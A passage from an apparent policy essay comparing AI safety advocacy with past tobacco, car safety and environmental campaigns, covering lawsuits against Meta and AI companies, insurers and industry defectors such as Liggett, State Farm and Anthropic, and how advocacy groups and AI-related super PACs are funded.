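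The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the same day, so smokers paid for most of the settlement. The increase was hard on people who couldn't quit, but it probably reduced smoking more than the marketing limits did, since teenagers in particular buy fewer cigarettes when the price goes up.

Congress's auditors found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 3.5 percent of the settlement money into tobacco control and about 23 percent into covering budget shortfalls. The states came to depend on the payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond.

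The agreement also set no standard for cigarettes themselves, such as a limit on nicotine or tar, and created no agency that could set one. The attorneys general had sued over medical bills and false statements, and they could get only terms the companies would accept. The car safety law took six months to pass and let federal officials set standards for cars. After 44 years of lawsuits, no one had gained that power over cigarettes.

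### Meta changes its apps

Thousands of young people, school districts and local governments are suing social media companies, accusing them of designing apps to addict children. Michigan Public (2026) compares these lawsuits with the tobacco suits of the 1990s. The first trial opened in Los Angeles in January 2026, and in March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In a separate case that month, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for failing to protect children from predators, according to Claims Journal (2026).

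Other cases chosen for early trials ended in settlements, and one plaintiff dropped the suit. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) also reports that another New Mexico case, over misleading statements on privacy and hate speech, brought a $25 billion penalty in October. Meta said it would appeal that penalty, and the Associated Press reported in July that the company had appealed the Los Angeles verdict.

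A coalition of state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas reached a separate agreement for more than $1 billion.

| | Cigarette companies, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $206 billion over 25 years | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
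| Marketing | No billboards, cartoons or branded clothing | No misleading statements about safety features |
| Product | No changes | Two-hour daily limit and overnight block for teenagers, which only a parent can lift |
| Outside checks | Companies publish their documents | Independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general |
| Suits by individuals | Continue | Continue |

Meta's settlement is better than the tobacco one in the respect that matters most here, because it changes the product. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that the limits are legally binding, so Meta can't quietly drop them as it could a company policy. The payment is less impressive, at a minimum of about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of the $201 billion in revenue that the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) gives for 2025. As with tobacco, politicians will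 decide how to spend much of the money. California's share is supposed to go toward young people's mental health, but the legislature and governor have the final say, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

One term of Meta's agreement with the states addresses a concern that AI companies also raise, that a firm that becomes safer on its own may lose customers to its rivals. If other big platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and the overnight block gets longer. Meta would also pay the states another $5 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta has still urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures, which suggests that it worries more about facing stricter rules than its rivals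 do than about paying the $5 billion.

### Is a chatbot a product?

If a dangerous defect in a lawn mower injures someone, that person can usually make the manufacturer pay without proving that the company was careless. Software companies have argued that this rule, strict product liability, covers physical goods but not apps, which they describe as services or speech.

Courts have disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately in 2023 and treated some, such as weak parental controls, as possible product defects. In the Los Angeles cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product claims that year but allowed negligence claims, and plaintiffs won the first trial on negligence. Plaintiffs can therefore win without strict liability, but they then have to prove that the company was careless.

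The leading chatbot ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

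Most suits against OpenAI are at an early stage. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs, wrote in May that courts were still working through threshold questions. More suits have been filed since. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued, alleging that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

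Two groups of cases involve mass shootings, which are closer to the harms that safety advocates fear. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September, people who were at the school filed 30 complaints accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). A widow has also sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

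That defense resembles the one cigarette companies used for the years before 1964, and it should weaken with each new case. It also gives plaintiffs a reason to request internal documents about what OpenAI's staff and systems detected. These documents could interest Congress as much as a jury. But companies often settle on terms that keep their documents secret. Humphrey made publication a condition of Minnesota's settlement, but a family that needs the money may not be able to hold out for that.

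### Suing over a disaster that has not happened

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive marketing, strict liability and public nuisance (interfering with a right that belongs to the public). Mealey's reported that OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September.

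On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The request cites the Hugging Face breach and Altman's own call for a slowdown. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the request says that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

On November 12, four nonprofits went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One of the nonprofits is Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971. Public Citizen announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed it. No judge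 had ruled on the suit when the news site Bot Mutiny reported on it (*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

Advocates in the tobacco cases needed internal documents to show what the companies knew. In a case against frontier AI companies, nonprofits can quote the companies' leaders, who have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, but the rest of the case is much harder to make.

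The private plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which since 2004 has allowed them to sue only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier to show in 2023 by accepting that an organization can lose money when it diverts staff time to fight a harmful practice. An attorney general doesn't have to show any loss, which gives Florida an advantage. The test would be harder to meet in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2013 that a future injury must be "certainly impending."

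The nonprofits must also show that the companies are acting unlawfully or unfairly. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint names five practices, including building AI that improves itself. But the groups that fought DDT could cite a federal pesticide law, and Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. Only the state's attorney general can sue under California's AI safety law. A judge might well decide, as the Suffolk County judge did about DDT, that legislators should settle the question.

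Courts also usually want evidence that harm is likely before they block a dangerous activity. Suppose a judge became convinced that a model had a 5 percent chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, more than occur on American roads in a year, yet the harm would still be unlikely. Judges sometimes give weight to how bad an outcome would be, but stopping five of the world's richest companies on that basis would be extraordinary, and it would leave their competitors free to continue.

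Suing after a disaster isn't a good substitute, even if there is someone left to sue. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent a $20 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. A suit that asks only for a halt, before anyone has suffered the loss, needs other funding because it offers no damages for a contingency-fee lawyer to share, though the chatbot and shooting cases can attract such lawyers.

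## Insurers and companies that break with their industry

Rich companies have backed some lawsuits for public safety. In 1981 State Farm, the largest car insurer in the United States, sued the federal government for dropping a rule meant to protect people who didn't wear seat belts. State Farm could afford one of Washington's best law firms and expected to save money if it won.

Companies also break with their industries over safety. A firm that already makes a safer product may want the law to require one, and a firm that can comply cheaply may welcome a rule that costs its rivals more. Others accept regulation because they are losing in court and want protection from lawsuits.

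In *Virtuous Capture*, Matthew Wansley (2015) argues that advocates should use these motives. An agency is usually called "captured" when it serves the firms it regulates, and Wansley thinks capture can be good if the firms doing it profit from safety. His main example is a tax on carbon emissions, which the fossil fuel industry could easily block in 2015. Congress could first subsidize clean energy firms, which would grow richer and later lobby for the tax. This partly avoids Olson's problem, because nobody has to organize the millions of people who would benefit.

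Wansley argues that the fossil fuel industry's managers, shareholders and lobbyists have little reason to fight the subsidies, because they often move on before a slow threat harms the industry. An industry that is powerful in Washington may still be weak in a particular state, and legislators find it easier to give money to one industry than to tax another.

California had subsidized renewable energy since the 1970s. In 2010, two Texas oil companies paid for a ballot measure to undo the state's climate law. Chevron and the state's Chamber of Commerce stayed out of it, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility that had invested heavily in renewables, gave money to the campaign against it. The measure lost badly. The legal scholar Eric Biber, whose research Wansley relies on, concedes that some companies may have stayed out because they expected the measure to lose.

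Wansley also gives an example of the strategy going wrong. Some environmentalists supported ethanol, a fuel made from corn, though its producers wanted to sell it whether or not it reduced pollution. Corn producers lobbied successfully for laws in 2005 and 2007 that put more ethanol in gasoline. The laws did little for the environment and may have raised food prices in poor countries.

### Why insurers wanted air bags

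Insurers were not early allies of the car safety movement. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Nader accused them of having known about dangerous car designs for years. He wrote that they had accepted confidential payments from carmakers for some claims, as Weingroff recounts. Insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, but at first it mainly supported other people's work, according to the institute's *Who we are*.

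This changed after February 1969, when William Haddon, the first head of the federal car safety agency, left to run the institute. Haddon was a doctor who thought protection should work without anyone having to remember to use it, and he turned the institute into a research organization.

Insurers can profit when injuries fall, even though they can charge more when accidents cost more, because they set their prices before they know what the claims will be. Suppose an insurer charges a driver $500 and expects $450 in claims. If safer cars cut the claims to $420, the insurer keeps the extra $30 until competition brings the price down. Wansley adds that insurers dislike unpredictable losses. A jury's award for a serious head injury is much harder to predict than the price of a replacement air bag.

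Even so, insurers were slow to act. In 1970 the safety agency proposed a rule that would in practice have required air bags. Allstate was the only car insurer to comment, and it asked the agency to start with the front passenger seat, according to Martin Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005). Albaum worked for an insurer that supported air bags and sat on the institute's board for 18 years, so he is well informed but not neutral.

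General Motors (GM) was at first more enthusiastic about air bags than most insurers were. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts, and the company offered to make air bags standard in its 1975 cars. Ford ran advertisements against the air bag rule, and Ford, Chrysler and American Motors challenged it in court. GM later joined the opposition.

The companies that made air bags had the most to gain from a rule, but the carmakers were their customers. At a public meeting in 1970, the supplier Eaton praised the proposal and then said that nobody could meet its timetable. In 1981, several suppliers urged the government to encourage air bags but avoided supporting the rule. Wansley's theory predicts this caution, because a supplier that lobbies against its customers may lose them.

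### The State Farm case

The government had imposed, changed, dropped and restored the rule in about 60 official notices. The 1977 version required automatic protection in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Carmakers could install air bags or automatic belts, which were attached to the door and went around people without their having to do anything. The agency predicted that 60 percent of new cars would have air bags.

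By 1981, however, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them off. The Reagan administration concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little, so it revoked the rule that October.

Allstate had led the insurers on air bags for years, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on Reagan's decision. Haddon had persuaded State Farm's general counsel that automatic protection worked better, and he in turn persuaded the chief executive to sue. A federal appeals court ruled for State Farm in 1982. The government and the carmakers then took the case to the Supreme Court, which decided it in June 1983.

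The first issue was how closely judges should examine a decision to drop a rule. The carmakers were again represented by Lloyd Cutler, who had negotiated the wording of the 1966 law for them. They argued that courts should treat dropping a rule as leniently as never making one. Justice Byron White's opinion for the Court, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), rejected this argument because the 1966 law applies the same standard of review to making and revoking a safety rule.

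Under that standard, a court must overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Judges can't overrule an agency just because they would have decided differently, but the agency has to look at the evidence and explain how it led to the decision. An agency fails to meet the standard if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

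The air bag question was easy, and all nine justices agreed on it. If the agency worried that people would detach their belts, it could have stopped accepting those belts and required air bags. It still believed that air bags worked, but it never discussed requiring them when it explained its decision. The carmakers' lawyers gave the Court several reasons not to require them, such as the difficulty of fitting air bags in small cars. White answered that a court can consider only the reasons the agency itself gave.

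The justices split 5 to 4 over detachable belts. The agency had said it couldn't count on belt use rising by even 5 percentage points. White accepted that an agency may drop a rule because its benefits are uncertain, but said this agency had overlooked inertia. People have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of drivers wore belts some of the time, and the new belts might protect them on their other trips. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, found the agency's explanation adequate. He added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

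The majority also faulted the agency for how it treated automatic belts that owners could not detach. The agency had assumed, without giving a reason, that drivers would hate these belts as much as they had hated the device that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Unlike that device, the belts didn't stop anyone from driving.

The Court sent the decision back to the agency rather than ordering the government to require air bags. According to Nader's *Supreme Court Decision*, GM called the ruling narrow and procedural. That was accurate, but the ruling still limited what the administration could do. James Burnley, then the Transportation Department's top lawyer, told Albaum that the department couldn't have satisfied the Court just by justifying the same decision better.

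In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule that, as the U.S. Department of Justice later described it, phased in automatic protection over four years from September 1986. Dole promised to cancel the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. Carmakers lobbied hard for these laws, but too few met the conditions, so the rule stayed. It still allowed automatic belts, but car buyers preferred air bags.

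The rule was not the insurers' idea, and someone else might have sued if they hadn't. Nader and Joan Claybrook, a former head of the safety agency, had also fought the decision. But the insurers had money and were hard to dismiss as enemies of business. They paid for studies by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, who put the rule's net benefits at $2.5 billion. Some also bought cars with air bags. Nader wrote that Travelers had bought 1,450 Ford Tempos equipped with them.

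State Farm's pricing weakened its argument. The company refused to give discounts for cars with air bags until it had enough claims to measure the savings, and the government's lawyers pointed out that this was much like the agency's own uncertainty. State Farm replied that it expected fewer losses but couldn't yet say how many fewer. That answer is reasonable, but it also shows that a company can support a safety rule before it is willing to lower its prices based on the savings it expects.

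### Liggett changes sides

Liggett was the smallest of the five major cigarette companies, and by the mid-1990s it was running out of money. Frontline's *1996* reports that its owner, Bennett LeBow, thought the company would go bankrupt if just one of the states suing over smokers' medical bills won. In March 1996 Liggett settled with five states and with the lawyers in a large class action, after talks it kept secret from the other companies.

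A second settlement, on March 20, 1997, covered 22 states. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and it agreed to print a warning about addiction on its packs. It also promised to hand over documents about the whole industry and let its employees testify. Arizona's attorney general said Liggett was "turning state's evidence," according to The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks*. The Independent reported that Philip Morris got a temporary court order blocking the documents' release.

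The states got very little money. Liggett promised them a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, but it had lost $14.6 million in 1996 and had no profits to share. The states made the deal for the evidence. Liggett later benefited from the deal, because the national settlement of 1998 required it to pay only if its market share rose above about 1.65 percent, while its larger rivals had to pay on nearly everything they sold.

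William Novelli, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called Liggett's 1997 settlement "the first major break in their ranks" in a statement that day (Novelli, 1997). Three months later the largest companies announced their own deal with the states. Liggett's defection may have hurried them, but the other lawsuits and the documents Minnesota was obtaining also put pressure on them. Liggett was nearly bankrupt and had a tiny market share, so it probably mattered more as a witness than as an example to the other companies.

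### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. In the 1990s it helped fight the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority to do so. Philip Morris then began asking Congress to give the agency that authority. In 2004 it negotiated a bill with congressional staff and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. A similar bill became law in June 2009.

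Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied Philip Morris's internal documents for a 2005 article in *Tobacco Control*. They concluded that the company wanted regulation to make itself look responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act," suggesting that Philip Morris wanted to protect its market dominance. The law's terms give some support to both explanations.

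| Term of the 2009 law | Benefit to health | Benefit to Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advertising | Children see fewer cigarette advertisements | Rivals find it harder to win customers from Marlboro |
| FDA review of new products, with an exemption for those on sale in February 2007 | The agency can keep out more harmful products | Established brands face less new competition |
| FDA may reduce nicotine, but not to zero, and may not ban cigarettes | The agency can make cigarettes less addictive | The company knows it can keep selling them |
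| Ban on flavored cigarettes, except menthol | Fewer sweet cigarettes that appeal to children | Its menthol brands stay on sale |

The exemption for menthol attracted the most criticism. About three-quarters of Black smokers chose menthol cigarettes, and seven former federal health secretaries protested that the bill left those smokers unprotected. The sponsors seem to have accepted the exemption to keep Philip Morris's support. But it was even more valuable to Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, Newport, and opposed the law, so the exemption can't have been purely a way to hurt Philip Morris's competitors.

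Health groups accepted these terms because they thought a bill opposed by the whole industry would fail again. The 1998 tobacco bill had fallen three votes short in the Senate, and the 2009 bill passed by 79 to 17. Philip Morris's support probably won over some Republicans. But the Democrats and their allies also had 14 more seats than in 1998, and some senators vote for a bill they dislike once it is certain to pass. The company's support had not been enough in earlier years, when Republicans controlled the House or the White House.

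Reynolds and Lorillard sued to overturn parts of the law two months after President Obama signed it. Philip Morris did not join them.

### Insurers and AI

Car insurers wanted air bags because they were already paying for crashes. Many insurers are trying to avoid having to pay for harm caused by AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Businesses commonly buy general liability insurance to cover claims that they have injured someone. An insurer that adds the exclusion to such a policy doesn't have to pay if generative AI caused the injury. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to do so yet.

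Insurers mainly worry that one fault could cause many losses at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said in 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not with a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at the same time. Car crashes are mostly independent, so their yearly total is fairly easy to predict, whereas a dangerous flaw in a popular AI model could harm every customer in the same week.

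Frontier AI companies have found it hard to buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle a single copyright case.

Some insurers do cover AI, with conditions. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI systems that perform badly, and it assesses each system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup with a former Anthropic employee among its founders, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them. These conditions give businesses a reason to improve their systems even without a law from Congress. But the policies mostly concern ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information.

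Wansley proposes requiring insurance, which would give insurers a financial interest in safer AI. He warns that insurers may resist, as car insurers did for decades when states wanted to make every driver buy a policy. A requirement would also do less to reduce the worst risks, because an insurer, like an AI company, can't lose more than it is worth. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957 by requiring nuclear plants to buy private insurance and promising public money for damage above the policy limit.

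### Anthropic and its rivals

Anthropic has supported safety laws more often than any other frontier company. It did not support SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as first written. After Senator Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic had asked for, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed the weaker SB 53, three weeks before it became law.

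Anthropic also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that it was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency rule instead. Anthropic was less helpful on New York's RAISE Act. Its cofounder Jack Clark said he worried that the bill was too broad, and the company supported it only after the governor and sponsors agreed to weaken it.

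The table compares the companies' positions on SB 1047 and on the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers.

| Company | SB 1047, after amendment | European code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said its benefits likely outweighed its costs | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

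OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. In spring 2026, it supported an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for many catastrophic harms if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. By September, OpenAI was urging Congress to pass a safety law, so the two companies now agreed that there should be one.

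### A real split or a clever incumbent?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get rules that it already meets and that smaller companies can't afford. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 required little new of it. It also supports limits on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

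SB 53 is a poor example of this strategy, because its main duties don't apply to small companies. Anthropic's most serious rivals are OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the cost of writing a safety plan is negligible for all three. But complying costs Anthropic little too, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it is sincere.

A company's position on costly rules is more informative. The Illinois bill would have protected Anthropic from lawsuits too, so by opposing it the company turned down something valuable. That opposition and the money Anthropic has given to a group that supports pro-regulation candidates are both better evidence of a real split than its endorsement of SB 53. Anthropic may still be acting out of self-interest, since a company that expects to cause fewer disasters than its rivals benefits when each company has to pay for its own. Wansley wants advocates to use this kind of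 self-interest.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act suggests the limits of its alliance with advocates. The company has helped them win transparency laws, but it has also asked for weaker versions of stricter bills. Senator Cantwell's proposal for an audit before each release would test the alliance more, because it could delay Anthropic's own products. Advocates who want to halt frontier development can't expect the company's help, and some of them are suing it.

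An endorsement is also less useful than what Liggett supplied. It helps legislators answer other companies that call a rule unworkable, but it doesn't show what those companies know about their own products.

Advocates also cannot be sure that a company's position will last. Edward Cole retired from GM in 1974, and in 1981 the company closed the unit that had developed its air bags.

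## Who pays for public-interest advocacy

State Farm could afford its own lawyers when it sued over air bags, but most public-interest groups that sued around 1970 could not. Their suits usually offered no damages from which a lawyer could take a contingency fee. A few foundations paid for these cases instead, and the Ford Foundation gave more than all the other donors combined.

### Ford's law firms

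The Ford Foundation was then the largest in the country. Under its president McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, it supported civil rights lawsuits and then tried the same method on pollution. It gave $100,000 for suits against DDT and $410,000 to launch the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) in 1970, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. By 1977 Ford had given NRDC $2.6 million.

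Smaller foundations sometimes took the risk of funding a new firm first. *Public interest law* (1976) recounts that several of them gave start-up grants to the Center for Law and Social Policy in Washington. The center won early rulings on DDT and the Alaska oil pipeline in the spring of 1970, and Ford gave it a major grant after its first year. Jaffe (1976), an account of the program published with Ford's help, covers 16 such firms.

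The best count comes from *Balancing the Scales of Justice* (1976), a report by the Council for Public Interest Law, which Ford had helped create. The council surveyed 86 groups in 1975, and the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy* gives the main results. About 70 percent of the groups had started between 1969 and 1974. They employed 589 lawyers, roughly one in every 700 American lawyers, and had received $61 million from donors over five years, more than half of it from Ford. The average group had about seven lawyers and received about $140,000 a year in donations.

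Most of this money arrived too late to help pass the first safety laws. Congress had regulated car safety four years before NRDC opened, and it passed the Clean Air Act the year NRDC was getting started. The Ford Foundation mainly paid for lawyers who made agencies carry out existing laws.

### The 1969 tax law

Some of Ford's other grants had made enemies in Congress. The foundation had paid for voter registration in Cleveland shortly before the city elected its first Black mayor, and had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. It had also supported an experiment with local school boards in New York that worsened racial conflict.

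The Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed penalty taxes on private foundations that paid for lobbying or election campaigns. It also restricted their voter registration grants and taxed their investment income at 4 percent. Senators considered making foundations close after 40 years but dropped the idea.

The law did not count lawsuits or arguments before a regulatory agency as lobbying. A foundation that wanted cleaner air couldn't pay someone to ask Congress for a stricter law, but it could pay a lawyer to sue under the existing one. This probably pushed foundations toward the courts, although the Ford Foundation had already begun moving that way.

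In October 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put even that at risk. It stopped approving tax exemptions for new public-interest law firms while it studied whether they qualified, and warned that donors might not be able to deduct their gifts. Foundations were unlikely to support a firm without an exemption, and NRDC was still waiting for one. Senators from both parties protested, as did the head of President Nixon's own environmental council.

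The IRS backed down within about five weeks. Its new rules required a firm to represent a broad public interest, have a board that its own lawyers did not control, and report its cases every year. They also barred the firm from charging clients ordinary fees. The conditions were tolerable, but the episode showed how easily an agency could cut off a group's money. In 1966 the IRS had taken away the Sierra Club's right to receive tax-deductible gifts after the club ran newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon.

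### Nader's finances

Ralph Nader wanted to lobby, so he needed money that did not come from foundations. Some of it came from General Motors, which paid $425,000 in 1970 to settle his lawsuit over its use of detectives against him. Nader kept about $280,000 after paying his lawyers and promised to spend it on monitoring the company.

Nader paid his young lawyers about $4,500 a year, when a large New York firm would have started them at about $15,000. Each of them was in effect donating more than $10,000 a year, so comparing budgets alone understates the resources these groups had.

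In 1971 Nader's new group, Public Citizen, began asking for $15 donations through newspaper advertisements and letters. About 62,000 people sent roughly $1.1 million in the first year or so. They could have benefited from the group's work without giving anything, but $15 is a small price for supporting someone you admire, and Nader was famous by then. A less famous advocate would have found it much harder to raise money this way, because most people throw such letters away and someone still has to pay for the postage.

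Gifts to Public Citizen were not tax-deductible, so the organization was free to lobby. Nader also helped college students set up research groups funded by a small fee charged to every student, who could ask for it back. This avoided the free-rider problem by requiring action only from students who did not want to give.

### Did funders tame the groups?

In 1958 the law professor Philip Mechem worried that foundation grants would compromise law schools, because "the power to pay means power to control." The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes him in a history of the Ford Foundation's civil rights grants, which went mainly to established organizations working in law and education. Ford intervened more directly with the environmental groups. It recommended that NRDC's founders, New York lawyers who had fought the Storm King power plant, merge with a group of law students, mostly from Yale, and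 they did, according to SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*. Ford also asked former presidents of the American Bar Association to advise it on the work of public-interest law firms.

Still, the firms were bold. NRDC used Ford's money to sue the Army Corps of Engineers over dams. In *Public Citizens* (2021), the historian Paul Sabin argues that the movement attacked government agencies so persistently that it helped weaken liberals' faith in government. Ford's leaders had come from government themselves and presumably did not want this result.

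It's hard to tell whether a funder made a group more moderate or chose one that was already moderate, because the results look similar. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied grants to the civil rights movement and found that foundations mostly responded to protests already under way, then gave to professional organizations rather than to the protesters. Ford seems to have done something similar. Its influence shows most in the groups' methods, since it was paying for lawsuits by well-qualified lawyers and not for marches. I see less evidence that it changed what the groups wanted.

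### When the grants ended

In 1979 Ford began phasing out its support for ten of the firms. Aron and Hufstedler's *Trends in Funding* nevertheless reports that the total resources of public-interest law groups rose 51 percent, from $70.1 million in 1975 to $105.6 million in 1983. Prices rose by about 85 percent over those years, so resources grew in real terms only if the figures are already adjusted for inflation. Even if they are, individual firms could have struggled while the total rose. The Citizens Communications Center, which had challenged broadcasters' licenses, became part of Georgetown University's law school.

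The environmental groups had an easier time because they could recruit members by mail. They also hoped to recover their legal fees from their opponents when they won. In the Alaska pipeline case in 1975, the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not award these fees unless a statute allowed it. But the Clean Air Act already did, and Congress added similar provisions to other laws.

Ford was still an important funder in 1983, and *Rights into Action*, by Hershkoff and Hollander, describes its support for litigation groups through the 1990s. The groups had most of a decade to become known before Ford began to withdraw, more time than most new organizations get.

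### Where AI safety money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the AI safety donor most like Ford. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given several hundred million dollars for work on AI risk, much of it for research and training. The 1969 rules still keep private foundations out of lobbying and elections, so campaign money has had to come from other sources.

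The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on state bills, does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The group and Encode hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in January.

In elections, both sides rely on super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but must name their donors. Their spending counts as independent expenditure, meaning they don't coordinate it with any campaign. Both sides also have linked nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors. The largest network on the industry side, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants one light federal law to override state rules. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. A third set of groups, which *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls AI populists, objects mainly to the industry's power.

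| | Industry side | Safety and populist side |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action |
| Other donors | Investor Ron Conway | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; AI company employees; teachers' unions; Ripple cofounder Chris Larsen |
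| Independent expenditures to November 6, 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition has less effect than it seems to, because a gift that pays for policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, but it was probably still the largest single donor.

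### Are the advocates outspent?

The advocates were not outspent on candidates in 2026. Gage's totals come from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. In mid-April, Transformer (2026) reported that the industry side was still ahead, by $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

The industry's November total looks slightly low. Three weeks earlier, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million. Another tracker counted $79 million for both sides together, compared with Gage's $72.3 million. But even if the industry had spent all of that $6.7 million difference, its total would be about $34.6 million, still almost $10 million less than the other side's.

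The November totals are provisional because super PACs' next reports were not due until December 3. They should be close to the final figures, since committees have to report large independent expenditures within a day or two as an election approaches. The December reports are more useful for information on late donors and leftover cash. By comparison, President Trump's super PAC spent about $471 million (Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*), more than six times as much as both AI camps together.

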